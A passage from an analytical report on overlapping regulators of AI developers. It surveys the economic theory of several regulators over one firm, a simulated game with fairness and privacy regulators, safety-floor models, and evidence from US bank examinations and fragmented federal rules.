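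The firm's private knowledge of its costs adds another distortion. Caro Burnett and Carrasco (2011), in *Coordination and the Provision of Incentives to a Common Regulated Firm*, attribute it to the order in which regulators act, which lets one free-ride on information the other has obtained from the firm. In their own model, the regulators act at the same time, and coordination makes no difference if they know the firm's costs. When only the firm knows its costs, uncoordinated regulators monitor it more than coordinated ones would but set laxer cost targets, and the firm puts less effort into cutting costs. An AI developer under two uncoordinated regulators might similarly face more audits and looser standards.

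Britain's water industry had a similar conflict. After privatisation in 1989, Ofwat controlled prices and a separate body regulated the environment. Ofwat's mandate covered the water companies' financial health but no environmental aims. *Multiregulation in developing countries* (Aubert and Laffont, 2000) reports that the two regulators' incentives for investment were often conflicting and unclear. This supports Baron's premise that the two mandates conflict, but it doesn't show that the environmental side usually wins.

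An AI developer fits Baron's model only loosely. As in the model, it has private information, and authorities with conflicting mandates regulate it one after another. But no commission sets its prices or has a duty to keep it in business, and customers who dislike its prices can often switch to a rival. A defence ministry that depends on one company's models comes closest to Baron's commission. If another authority imposed expensive safeguards on that company, the ministry might have to pay more for the same service.

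### Common agency

*Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) gives the general theory of one firm with several regulators. Several "principals", such as government agencies, each set rewards or penalties for the firm that depend on results. They all see the results but not what the firm did to produce them. The firm adds up the incentives and does what suits it best.

Bernheim and Whinston proved that whatever the firm ends up doing, the agencies get it done at the lowest possible total cost, because each agency can cancel the others' offers. If one agency promises 5 for a certain result, another can set a penalty of 5 for the same result and then add the incentive it prefers. Each agency can in effect redesign the whole package, so none leaves a wasteful one in place.

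Splitting authority often leads the firm to do the wrong thing. Suppose extra safety work is worth 10 to two agencies together and costs 6 in additional rewards to the firm. A single authority would pay for it. When the agencies act separately, each weighs only its half of the gain, 5, against the full cost of 6, and neither pays. With three agencies, the total gain would have to exceed 18 before any of them would pay. Bernheim and Whinston derive this free riding for cases in which getting more effort from the firm exposes it to more risk, for which it wants compensation.

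Principals lose nothing by acting separately if the firm already prefers what they jointly want, if it doesn't care which action it takes, or if it is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about its average payoff. In these cases, cooperating principals would lose nothing by being unable to see what the firm does. In nearly all other cases, principals do worse by acting separately than by cooperating.

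A large AI developer might be close to risk-neutral about an ordinary fine, which would make divided authority fairly harmless for routine breaches. This reasoning doesn't extend to disasters, because a company can't lose more than it owns, and the law may cap the penalty far below that, as the EU's AI Act does. Regulators can't easily see how much care a developer takes in its daily work, which is the hidden action that the theory requires, but they do see some of the results, such as test scores and accidents.

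Splitting authority between two regulators can strengthen a firm's incentives as well as weaken them. In Thanacoody's own model, two regulators both want a monopolist to cut its costs, and each bears a political cost when it gives the firm money. If they act at the same time, they share that cost, so each is more willing to reward the firm, and incentives are stronger than under one regulator, sometimes excessively so. If they act in turn, the leader holds back and leaves the follower to pay. Incentives are then generally weaker, but Thanacoody finds that welfare is higher. To predict whether two AI offices will push a developer too little or too hard, an analyst would need to know whether they mainly split the benefits of its effort or the cost of rewarding it.

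Bernheim and Whinston suggest two solutions that don't require the principals (here, the agencies) to cooperate. An outsider could pay the agencies according to results, as long as the outsider never deals with the firm. Or the agencies could make all their offers to an intermediary, and only the intermediary would deal with the firm. The second solution fails if an agency can still go to the firm directly, and American AI agencies can do so by letter or phone call.

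### When a release needs every permit

Regulators can also charge a firm a fee for permission, in money or in effort. Suppose the value of new AI models to their developers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a developer releases a model if its value exceeds the total fees. The share of models released is then 1 minus the total fees.

A single regulator that charges a fee f earns f(1 − f). To maximize revenue, it sets f to 1/2, so half of the models are released.

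Now suppose each release needs permits from regulators A and B, whose fees are a and b. A earns a(1 − a − b), so its best fee is (1 − b)/2. B's best fee is (1 − a)/2. Both conditions hold only when each charges 1/3. The total fee is then 2/3, and only a third of the models are released. With n regulators, each charges 1/(n + 1), and the share of models released is also 1/(n + 1).

| Permits needed | Fee for each permit | Total fees | Share of models released | Regulators' combined revenue |
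|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 1/6 | 0.14 |

This example illustrates the anticommons problem. When A raises its fee, some developers give up, so B loses revenue. Each regulator ignores the loss its fee causes the other. This hurts developers, and the two regulators together collect less than a single regulator would.

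In *Two Dimensions of Regulatory Competition*, Parisi, Schulz and Klick call it concurrent competence when a firm needs a permit from both regulators. They generalise an example by the economists Buchanan and Yoon, in which a driver needs a permit from each of the two owners of a car park. Under what they call alternative competence, a permit from either regulator is enough. If the two permits are identical, every developer goes to the regulator that charges less. Each regulator gains by undercutting the other until both charge nothing, and every model is released.

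In the general case, Parisi and colleagues prove only that the fees fall below the level the regulators would choose together. One regulator's permit may not be a perfect substitute for the other's, perhaps because customers trust it more. Suppose regulators A and B charge fees a and b, and that A's share of models is (1 − 2a + b)/2 and B's is (1 − 2b + a)/2. If A charges more than B, it loses some developers but not all of them. Acting together, the regulators would charge 1/2 and half of the models would be released. Acting separately, each charges 1/3 and two thirds of the models are released.

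Whether more releases are good depends on the harm they do to other people, which the arithmetic leaves out. If each release does harm of 1/2, no model worth less than that to its developer should be released, and the single regulator's fee happens to be right. If the harm is 2/3, requiring two permits gives the right number of releases. If there is no harm, free permits are best. Parisi and colleagues accept that benevolent and fully informed regulators do best when they act as one. They prefer alternative competence for permits only if regulators mainly use their power to benefit themselves.

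A second permit also guards against mistakes. Aubert and Laffont set out a rule, based on work by the economists Sah and Stiglitz, for choosing between requiring two approvals and accepting either one. Suppose an office is as likely to pass a bad model as to reject a good one. Requiring both approvals is then better if the share of bad models times the harm each would do exceeds the share of good models times the value each would bring. If 5% of models are bad, the harm from a bad one has to be more than 19 times the value of a good one. An ordinary chatbot probably would not do that much harm, but a model that could help someone build a biological weapon might.

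As evidence, Parisi and colleagues compare China and Russia in the 1990s. China's central government could remove local officials who overregulated, and private business flourished. Russia's local governors answered to their own voters, different levels of government regulated the same businesses without coordinating, and private business did badly. The comparison fits the theory, but the two economies differed in so many other ways that we can't tell from it how much of the gap came from overlapping permits.

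AI regulation partly fits the anticommons assumptions. Several authorities can each block a product in some market, and each can ignore how it hinders the others' work. But few of them earn money from permits, and most American releases need no permit. Parisi and colleagues argue that revenue isn't essential, because the same logic holds informally whenever regulators' missions don't fully coincide. On this view, the burden an AI authority imposes is usually delay, paperwork or staff time. This may be worse than a fee, because nobody gains the time a developer loses.

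### When nobody acts

The results reverse if the authorities have the power to restrict rather than to permit. Parisi and colleagues predict that, by the authorities' own standards, there will be too many bans if either of two authorities can ban a product alone and too few if both must agree. Requiring agreement before anyone can regulate therefore risks inaction, but it also protects developers from overzealous authorities.

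When several authorities share power over a problem, all of them may fail to act, even if any one could lawfully act alone. The American legal scholar William Buzbee called this a "regulatory commons", because the problem clearly belongs to none of them. An authority that acts bears all the expense and political risk but shares the credit, and if none acts, the public can't tell which one to blame. As with the extra safety work under common agency, investigating a harmful use of AI may be worth the expense to two offices together but not to either alone, so neither investigates.

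Camacho and Glicksman argue that overlap protects the public against one body's inaction. That is therefore true only if some authority finds it worthwhile to act alone, which is plausible for a dramatic incident that brings an agency attention. It is less plausible for slow or scattered harms, such as AI-assisted fraud that involves consumer protection, banking and policing.

### Splitting authority to prevent capture

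So far, one regulator has done at least as well as two unless the two have some special advantage, such as a second chance to catch mistakes. The strongest reasons for separation rest on less favourable assumptions about government, such as that a regulator may hide what it learns about a firm in return for favours like a well-paid job later. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, show that splitting regulatory tasks between several such regulators can limit the harm from collusion and improve social welfare.

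Suppose, for example, that a developer wants to hide that its safety tests are cheap and that one of them went badly. Hiding both facts is worth 12 to the developer, and hiding only one is worth 4. A regulator that knew both could demand favours worth 12 for its silence, so the government would have to offer it a bonus of about 12 to report honestly. Now suppose that one office checks the costs and another checks the results. If either office reports honestly, the other's silence is worth only 4 to the developer, so a bonus of about 4 for each office, 8 in total, is enough.

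The example works only if each office asks for an amount that the developer is sure to accept. Laffont and Martimort likewise assume that regulators make collusive offers the firm will accept whatever its hidden characteristics. But an office might risk asking for more. If one office keeps quiet, the other's silence is worth 8 to the developer, because it raises the value of the developer's secrets from 4 to 12. An office that thinks there is a 75% chance that the other will keep quiet can therefore expect 6 from demanding 8. The government would then have to pay each office about 6, and separation would save nothing.

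The two offices must also not collude with each other. Aubert and Laffont call this the major weakness of the argument, because two regulators that collude perfectly behave like one. They say a government can make collusion harder by controlling what each regulator knows, since people who don't know each other's secrets find it harder to strike a deal. The capture argument is therefore in tension with the usual advice that agencies should share information. Thanacoody reports that Laffont and Martimort find that if one regulator reports first, the other has more scope to collude. Welfare is then lower than if both report at once, though still higher than with a single regulator.

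The permit arithmetic seems to imply instead that splitting authority makes corruption worse. If the fees are bribes, two corrupt offices whose permits a developer needs will demand 2/3 in total, while a single office will demand 1/2. The economists Shleifer and Vishny made a similar argument. Aubert and Laffont reply that it can mislead because it ignores the government's response. A government that expects collusion can change its regulators' rewards, and those rewards work better when the regulators don't coordinate.

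The first half of this argument applies to AI better than the second. Capture is a reasonable worry because a few AI companies employ many of the experts a regulator would need to hire. But civil servants' pay seldom depends on what they report, so governments may lack the response that Aubert and Laffont rely on. A legislature could still use budgets, promotions or public praise as weaker rewards. Without any of these, the permit arithmetic may be the better guide.

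Firms can also capture regulators by persuasion. In *The regulation of interdependent markets*, Fiocco and Scarpa model two firms that sell substitutes and lobby regulators to give more weight to their profits. A single regulator knows that more output from one firm makes the other's product less valuable, so a firm that lobbies successfully hurts its rival. Both firms therefore lobby too much. Separate regulators, one for each market, ignore the effect on the other market, which weakens the lobbying contest but leaves output uncoordinated. Fiocco and Scarpa find that separation is better if the products are close enough substitutes. AI developers also lobby in this way and sell similar products, but they mostly answer to the same authorities instead of having one each.

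Separation may help even when officials are honest, if they are rewarded only through the decisions that follow from their work. Aubert and Laffont describe a model by Dewatripont and Tirole in which an investigator can look for evidence for or against a decision. An investigator who has found good evidence for releasing an AI model, and whose reward depends on a decision, has no reason to look for evidence against release, because the two findings would cancel out. It's then better to have one office make the case for release and another make the case for delay. This is a better argument for separate safety and trade offices than for two safety offices.

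### A government that can't keep its promises

Separation can also help a government that has trouble keeping its promises. In the testing example, the regulator did best by asking high-cost developers for only two rounds. But a developer that accepts those terms reveals that its costs are high. A third round would then be worth 5 to the regulator and cost the developer 4, so both would gain by adding it. Low-cost developers can foresee this. Posing as a high-cost developer now brings them 6 instead of 4, and the regulator's average benefit falls from 10 to 9.5. The government would gain if it could credibly promise never to renegotiate.

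Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, explains the existence of multiple regulators by this limited ability to commit. In his model, two regulators who move one after the other leave the firm with a smaller informational rent than a single regulator would, but they also produce a less efficient result. The lost efficiency is only a drawback in a single deal, but it can be useful over a longer relationship, because regulators who are bad at striking efficient new deals are less likely to reopen old ones. Aubert and Laffont describe the regulators' rivalry as an indirect way for the government to commit to some inefficiency.

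Suppose a third round of tests needs the consent of two offices, and they can't agree on who should pay for it. The programme stays at two rounds, low-cost developers have less reason to pretend, and the average benefit is 10 again. But if the rivalry is so strong that the offices manage only one round, the benefit falls back to 9.5. Separation helps only if it causes roughly the right amount of inefficiency, which governments can't easily control.

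Aubert and Laffont also describe a variant by Olsen and Torsvik, which concerns the ratchet effect. A firm that does well this year can expect a tougher target next year, so it holds back. For example, a developer that could test a model thoroughly in two weeks might take six, so that the regulator doesn't make two weeks the rule. If the firm's regulated activities complement each other, several regulators who don't cooperate will leave it more profit in future than a single regulator would, so it has less to lose by showing what it can do.

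AI developers have good reason to doubt governments' promises, because administrations change and much of American AI oversight rests on voluntary agreements and letters. But the models in which splitting authority helps also depend on the firm having a secret that stays valuable for years. A developer's testing costs can change with every new AI model, so what a regulator learns this year may be of little use next year, and the developer has less reason to hide it. The split must also be harder to undo than the promise it replaces. The Secretary of Commerce can tell CAISI and the export-control office to agree, but no single official can do that to an American agency and the European Commission.

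## Simulated fairness and privacy regulators over one model builder

Economists developed the models of two regulators over one firm with power companies, water companies and permit offices in mind, so applying them to AI takes some guesswork. *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Yaghini, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies an AI case directly. It puts a fairness regulator and a privacy regulator over one company that builds a model, and simulates the game by training real image classifiers. The simulations are useful evidence about how a builder responds to two sets of fines, but much weaker evidence about how two regulators respond to each other.

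### The players and their losses

In the game, called SpecGame, the builder wants an accurate model and would sacrifice fairness and privacy to get it. One regulator limits the loss of fairness and the other the loss of privacy.

The fairness regulator limits disparity, which in most of the experiments is the difference between the percentage of one group that the model assigns to a class and the percentage of everyone else it assigns to that class. If a model labels 52% of one racial group as women and 47% of everyone else, the disparity is 0.05.

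The privacy regulator limits the privacy budget, written ε, a measure from the mathematical framework of differential privacy. The builder adds random noise during training so that nobody can learn much about any one person in the data. If the builder adds or removes one person's record, the probability of any result can change by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance for rare failures. That factor is about 2.7 for a budget of 1 and 148 for a budget of 5, so a larger budget means weaker privacy.

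The three losses are:

- Fairness regulator's loss = the disparity above its limit, or 0 if there is no excess
- Privacy regulator's loss = the privacy budget above its limit, or 0 if there is no excess
- Builder's loss = the model's error + λ₁ × fairness fine + λ₂ × privacy fine

Each regulator calculates its fine by multiplying the excess over its limit by a rate it chooses. The factors λ₁ and λ₂ convert the fairness and privacy fines, respectively, into equivalent lost accuracy, and only the builder knows them. The researchers estimated λ₁ at 0.3 and λ₂ at 0.01 for two sets of face images. With these values and both fine rates set to 3, exceeding the disparity limit by 0.05 is as bad for the builder as 4.5 percentage points of extra error, and exceeding the privacy limit by 1 is as bad as 3 points.

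Neither regulator's loss depends on the other's aim or on the model's accuracy. Each regulator is fully satisfied once the builder meets that regulator's limit, whereas the safety and trade authorities in the earlier game each had a preferred level of both outcomes. If one model can meet both limits, the two regulators do not conflict.

### Playing on a shared frontier

The researchers simulate the game with a procedure they call ParetoPlay:

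1. Before the game starts, they train many models with different limits on disparity and privacy. They keep the models that are Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other model is at least as good on accuracy, fairness and privacy and better on one of them. These models form the Pareto frontier, which every player can see.
2. The two regulators together pick a starting specification (a disparity limit and a privacy limit) from the frontier.
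3. The builder moves the model's settings a small step in the direction that most reduces its own loss, fines included.
4. The regulators take turns to choose a fine rate and move their own setting a step.
5. After every move, the player trains a new model at the new settings, and the frontier is recalculated with its results.

Steps 3 to 5 then repeat. In the builder-led version, the builder picks the starting point instead. Each step is a third smaller than the one before, because the players care less about later rounds.

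The frontier lets the players coordinate without talking to each other, as a traffic light does for drivers. Yaghini and colleagues prove that no player gains by offering a model off the frontier, since the others would soon discard it for a better one. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium.

### How the builder behaved

Most of the simulations used photographs of faces. On two datasets, UTKFace (about 24,000 images) and FairFace (about 98,000), the model classified people by gender and the fairness regulator compared racial groups. On a third, CelebA (about 203,000), the model classified people as smiling or not and the regulator compared men with women. The training method let the model decline to classify an image if doing so would break the disparity limit, so the researchers also tracked coverage, the share of images it classified. A fourth set of games used handwritten digits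 and a different training method. The researchers ran each experiment from five starting specifications and compared fine rates over 20 rounds of play.

In all four games without fines, the builder started within both the fairness and privacy limits, then drifted and ended in breach of one of them. This is unsurprising, since the builder seeks only accuracy, and it shows that a builder won't keep to a specification chosen without considering its response.

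The order of moves also mattered. On UTKFace, the models' accuracy and the share of questions they answered were both 5 percentage points higher on average when the builder led than when the regulators led. Disparity rose by only 0.02, but the privacy budget rose by 4, which multiplies the permitted change in probability by about 55. The researchers conclude that regulators should announce their limits first. In an earlier workshop version, Yaghini, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead highlighted that privacy was 3.76 times worse than required if regulators didn't go first.

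The shrinking steps may partly explain the size of this advantage. The builder gave accuracy a weight of 0.7 and coverage 0.3, so its gain from leading was worth 0.05. Both fine rates were 3, so if the regulator-led models sat exactly at the limits, the extra disparity and privacy budget would add about 0.14 in fines, and the builder would do better to move back. But steps that shrink by a third each time add up to only about three times the first one, so a game can stop before the players reach the point they prefer, which gives whoever picks the starting point a lasting influence on the result. The advice to move first is still sensible, but the figure of 4 shouldn't be read as an estimate for real regulators.

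### One regulator's fine and the other's problem

In the experiment most relevant to overlapping regulators, the regulators began with poorly chosen fines and then corrected them. With both fine rates at 1, many of the games broke the disparity limit by about 6 points. When the regulators raised both rates to 3, the fairness breaches disappeared but the privacy breaches grew, despite the higher privacy fine. According to the main text, raising the privacy rate to 4.5 then ended the last breach, although the appendix lists 4.5 as the fairness rate.

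An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a builder can breach the fairness limit by x and the privacy limit by y, and the accuracy it gains is worth 10x + 10y − x² − y² − xy to it. The last term makes each breach worth less as the other grows. The builder pays a fine on each unit of each breach.

| Fairness fine per unit | Privacy fine per unit | Fairness breach x | Privacy breach y |
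|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 7.5 | 9 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row both fines have risen, but the privacy breach is larger than before. The builder has lost the accuracy it gained from unfairness, so it gets more accuracy from weak privacy. If the privacy regulator responds with a fine of 9, the fairness breach comes back. A fairness regulator that looks only at its own results would think in the second row that it had solved its problem with little harm, because it would not see the larger privacy breach. A single authority, or two regulators that shared their results, could go straight to the fines in the last row.

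Fines can also work against the regulator that sets them. Among the rates the researchers tried, very high privacy rates sometimes weakened privacy, raising the privacy budget by 0.25 on average, especially when the fairness rate was low. They chose a privacy rate of 1.5 and a fairness rate of 3, which ended the fairness breaches without reducing accuracy. A lower fairness rate would have let the model answer up to 8% more questions.

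The two aims conflicted more directly in the game with handwritten digits. The fairness measure was the difference in how much accuracy two groups of digits lost to the privacy noise. Less noise improved both the builder's accuracy and this measure of fairness, so the builder's drift gave the fairness regulator a better result than it had asked for and the privacy regulator a worse one. Whether the aims of fairness and privacy regulators align or conflict can therefore depend on which definition of fairness the law uses.

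### The coordination that the game assumes

Yaghini and colleagues compare games led by the regulators with games led by the builder. In the regulator-led games, the two regulators choose the starting specification together, so the study doesn't test what happens when either regulator leads the other. A government therefore can't use these results to decide which of its agencies should go first.

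The shared frontier builds in more coordination than the central bank and the treasury had. They got stuck at an outcome that was worse for both than others within their reach, and ParetoPlay is designed to keep its players away from such outcomes. This design makes sense for recommending fines, since the researchers did not want to recommend wasteful results, but it prevents them from measuring how much is lost when regulators decide separately.

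An experimenter could measure that loss by having each regulator set its limit without knowing the other's, then comparing the resulting models with those from a joint choice. Strict limits on both sides would probably produce a model that refuses many questions. This would hurt users and the builder, but neither regulator's loss function would include that harm. Developers suffer similarly when each permit office ignores the others' fees. The builder in SpecGame also never leaves the market, so the game can't show the projects that excessive fines would prevent.

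The researchers defend the shared frontier by arguing that the players don't need identical data, only data about the same phenomenon. They tested this by giving the regulators FairFace and the builder UTKFace. The builder's model was about 2% more accurate than the regulators', but the game followed a similar path on both datasets and the builder generally stayed within the limits.

In one example, however, enforcement failed because models trained on the regulators' images couldn't reach a large disparity at the given privacy budget. The regulators saw no breach and imposed no fine, so the builder kept loosening its fairness setting and broke the limit on its own data. A second fairness regulator with different images might have caught this. SpecGame doesn't model that benefit of overlap because each of its regulators checks something different.

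The method would be harder to apply to the most capable models. A regulator can afford to train dozens of small face classifiers, but building a frontier for a large language model would take many expensive training runs, and there is no agreed single measure of such a model's safety. Yaghini and colleagues warn that fines that suit one task may be ineffective or too strict for another, even when the tasks are as similar as judging age and gender from a face. They also leave open which limits a regulator could enforce if the law capped its fines, as the EU's AI Act does.

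### One regulator and two firms

Other formal work suggests that dividing responsibility can cause problems even when regulators share a goal. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari study a single regulator that can set a minimum safety level for a model maker, for the specialist that adapts its model, or for both.

In their simplest example, the product earns revenue equal to its final safety level, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the firms split the revenue equally and face no regulation, each adds 0.25, because any further safety would cost a firm more than its half of the added revenue. The product reaches a safety level of 0.5, and each firm makes a profit of 0.25 − 0.0625, or about 0.19.

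Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 0.49. The model maker can add nothing, because the specialist will make up the whole difference. The specialist earns 0.245 and spends 0.240, which is just enough to keep it in business. The product ends up slightly less safe than with no rule at all, and the model maker's profit rises from 0.19 to 0.245. The same reasoning gives the results of other floors:

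| Floor | Safety added by the model maker | Final safety | Model maker's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the specialist | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the model maker | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 for the model maker, 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Only the last rule makes the product safer and both firms richer. The firms couldn't reach this outcome by themselves, because once the model maker had done its share, the specialist would gain by doing less than it had promised. The two floors in effect hold each firm to its promise.

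Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari prove that, with costs of this kind, some weak safety floor on the specialist alone will backfire however the two firms share the revenue, unless one takes all of it. A floor at or above the safety level the firms would have reached anyway can't backfire. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer gives the example of a company that adapts a general model to summarise doctors' notes.

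Suppose a health authority could regulate only that company and an AI office only the model maker. A modest safety floor from the health authority could then make the product less safe unless the AI office also acted. The health authority could prevent this on its own with a strict floor, but it would need to know how safe the product would have been without one, and a strict floor might leave the specialist with no profit. The two authorities would do better to set their floors together, even though both want safety.

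Laufer cautions that the model doesn't measure any existing law. The model also assumes that customers pay more for safer products, and it leaves out harm to anyone else. It's a better guide to ordinary product quality than to rare disasters, because customers may not notice a missing safeguard until a disaster happens.

### Several regulators with one aim, or several countries

Few formal models from 2025 and 2026 have several domestic authorities with different aims regulating one AI developer. An earlier model by Zhang, Yue and Fang (2022), in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance*, has one regulator and one firm. They argue that who should move first depends on the field, with one order for civilian uses and the opposite order for safety-critical and military ones. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds commentators who can investigate either the developer or the regulator.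 These commentators can partly act as a second authority, since they may expose a regulator that isn't doing its job, but they cannot issue fines or permits.

Other proposals give several regulators the same task. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), private regulators compete to sell their services to AI companies, and a government licenses and oversees them. *Both eyes open* (2023) studies such markets with evolutionary game theory, which follows how successful strategies spread through a population. Because companies choose their regulator, the main danger is that regulators will compete by being lenient. A company can't choose between a privacy authority and a competition authority, because it has to satisfy both.

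Countries, unlike private regulators in a market, often have different aims. *AI regulation*, an article on competition between jurisdictions, describes a three-step game. A government regulates, companies comply or look for a way around the rules, and the government then either tolerates the evasion or extends its rules across borders. The game can end with compliance, successful evasion, no regulation, or companies leaving the country. Companies can also share their gains from evasion with a government that helps them. In a ProMarket summary, the same researchers call the contest within one country the "local" game and the contest between countries the "global" game.

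A model builder's threat to leave is much weaker when the regulators belong to the same government, because moving a product out of one agency's jurisdiction usually means leaving the whole national market. Results about competition between countries therefore have little bearing on a safety office and a trade office in the same government. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* gives all its regulators the same aim and names competition between regulatory agencies as a subject for future work.

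## Measured costs of overlap: US banks and fragmented federal rules

No large dataset tracks how overlapping regulators affect AI developers, so the best measurements come from other industries. The main ones cover American banks that two regulators examine in turn, and publicly traded American companies whose business falls under several federal agencies. Overlap had costs in both cases, but not always because the regulators had different objectives.

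Overlap can be expensive even when authorities agree. It causes duplication when two offices require the same incident report on different forms, and inconsistency when they want the same outcome but set clashing rules or apply one rule with different strictness. Conflicting aims are harder to deal with, because a safety office and a trade office could share every document and still disagree about how much delay a test justifies. Officials can fix duplication by accepting each other's paperwork and inconsistency by agreeing on a standard, but conflicting aims require someone to choose between them.

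### Examiners who take turns

An American bank can get its charter from a state or from the federal government. A state-chartered bank answers to the state's banking department and to a federal regulator, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Examiners visit the bank and rate it from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The rating affects what the bank pays for deposit insurance and whether it may merge or open branches.

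*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used data on 6,626 banks from 1996 to 2010 to compare each bank's ratings under state and federal regulators. Comparing the ratings of different banks would reveal little about the regulators, because a bank chooses its charter and may pick the regulator it expects to be lenient. The study could compare ratings of the same bank because the Riegle Act of 1994 led state and federal examiners to take turns. They switch every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks, whatever condition the bank is in. Over thousands of banks, neither regulator should therefore consistently examine banks at worse times than the other.

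| Change in rating | By federal examiners | By state examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Downgrades | 3,665 (62%) | 2,281 (38%) |
| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 1,886 (69%) | 844 (31%) |
| Upgrades | 1,332 (45%) | 1,619 (55%) |

Federal examiners rated banks 0.095 points worse on average than state examiners did, equivalent to rating about one bank in ten a full notch lower. The gap was about a third of the typical variation in a single bank's rating over time. It was widest for management quality, where examiners have the most room for judgement. State examiners also tended to reverse federal downgrades at the next visit, so average ratings rose and fell as federal and state examiners took turns.

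During federal turns, banks reported slightly more capital, lower profits and more bad loans. The share of loans at least 90 days overdue or otherwise in serious trouble rose by about 0.04 percentage points, from an average of 1.16%. Agarwal and colleagues attribute these changes to federal examiners making banks correct their problems, which includes admitting to bad loans. The federal examiners' strictness did not visibly slow lending growth, at least in the short run. Some banks began adjusting their accounts two quarters before a federal visit, which probably narrowed the measured gap between the regulators.

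### Whose rating was right?

A gap between federal and state ratings shows that the regulators disagree, but either could be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues argue that the states were too lenient. The gap was about 40% larger in states whose bank failure rate was one standard deviation higher. It was also larger in states whose banks had repaid less of their government bailout money, and in states where the FDIC had to sell failed banks' assets at steeper discounts. A bank whose past ratings gap was one standard deviation larger was 40% more likely to become a "problem bank" later.

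This last result is weaker than it looks, because regulators define a problem bank as one with a rating of 4 or 5, and federal examiners who have rated a bank harshly may simply keep doing so. The study controls for a bank's past ratings, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Agarwal and colleagues also concede that interpreting the state-level patterns as causal would require further assumptions, and that the best rate of bank trouble isn't zero, since an economy needs some risky lending.

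The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), the association of state regulators, objected to an early version of the study. CSBS (2012) rejected the presumption that a harsher rating must be correct and complained that the researchers misunderstood how supervision works. State and federal examiners share their findings and often attend the same meetings, so a rating seldom reflects the judgment of only one regulator. This is a fair criticism of the idea that the two regulators act independently, but coordination should bring their ratings closer together and so, if anything, make the measured gap too small. CSBS also defended the "natural and productive tension" between the regulators as protection against both laxity and excessive zeal.

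The best evidence on that defence comes from the start of the rotation. Before it, both regulators examined a typical state-chartered bank in every cycle. Agarwal and colleagues compared such banks with similar federally chartered banks and thrifts (savings banks) for two years before and after the change. Once the regulators began taking turns, the state-chartered banks' ratings improved by 0.08 points relative to the comparison group, and their reported bad loans and expenses fell. Simultaneous examinations were therefore more expensive but apparently stricter, because a bank had to satisfy the tougher regulator every time. Alternating the examinations saved money but gave up some of this benefit of full overlap.

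Agarwal and colleagues doubt two possible defenses of alternating state and federal exams. One is that a quick state exam between two thorough federal ones uses staff efficiently, but a less thorough examiner would have no reason to reverse the thorough one's downgrades. The other is that banks confide more in a friendly examiner when a tough one is due next, but banks already had both kinds of examiner before the rotation began.

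### Why the states were softer

Agarwal and colleagues tested three possible reasons for the states' leniency and found the strongest support for concern about the local economy. When a state's unemployment was one standard deviation higher, its regulators were about 50% more lenient relative to their federal counterparts. A similar fall in house price growth made them about 20% more lenient, so state regulators were more lenient when banks were more likely to be in trouble.

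Lack of expertise explained some of the rest. The gap was smaller in states that spent more of their budget on training and had more experienced examiners. The size of the budget and the number of examiners per bank made no clear difference.

The remaining explanation for state regulators' leniency was corruption, including the hope of a well-paid job at a bank. But state regulators were tougher where more examiners later moved to financial firms, the opposite of what this explanation predicts. Agarwal and colleagues take such moves as a sign of good examiners. Measures of a state's corruption and integrity laws didn't predict leniency either. An earlier version of the paper (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012) still listed capture by the industry as a partial explanation. Such tests can only detect influence that leaves a trace in public data.

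Both regulators applied the same rules, so the study measures inconsistency in how strictly they enforced them. But much of that inconsistency came from a difference in aims that the rules didn't mention. State regulators apparently gave more weight to local jobs. In the model of a central bank and a treasury, different weights did no harm as long as the targets were the same, because two tools were enough to reach every target. A bank examiner has only one tool, the rating, and a rating that protects depositors may lead to job losses, so the weights matter.

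### Counting agencies in the Federal Register

The other large study, *Regulatory Fragmentation* (Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova, 2022), covers many industries but measures overlap less directly. It uses the full text of the Federal Register from 1994 to 2019. The Register is the US government's daily journal, in which agencies publish rules, proposed rules and notices. The researchers sorted the text into 100 topics with an algorithm that groups words that tend to appear together.

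A topic's fragmentation in a given year is 1 minus the sum of the squares of each agency's share of the words written on it. Fragmentation is 0 if one agency writes everything on the topic, 0.5 if two agencies write half each, and 0.9 if ten write a tenth each. The topic covering investment companies scored lowest, at 0.34, and freedom of information highest, at 0.95.

The same algorithm then measured how much of a company's annual report dealt with each topic. A company's fragmentation score is the average fragmentation of all topics, weighted by those shares. The hospital company HCA scored 0.73 and the bank Wells Fargo 0.87. Kalmenovitz and colleagues confirmed that more agencies mention the high-scoring companies by name in the Federal Register.

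They then compared each company with itself over time and with others in its industry in the same year, controlling for the amount of regulation on the company's topics and how many topics it dealt with. The table gives the change in the following year when a company's fragmentation rises by one standard deviation, about 0.027. According to the summary of the study in LeBow College of Business' *Regulators and Gatekeepers*, the changes are small shares of a standard deviation, so they don't mean that sales grew 4.2 percentage points more slowly.

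| Outcome a year later | Change, as a share of a standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Overhead costs relative to assets | +3.8% |
| Productivity | −3.2% |
| Return on assets | −4.7% to −5.0% |
| Sales growth | −4.2% |
| Asset growth | −5.7% |

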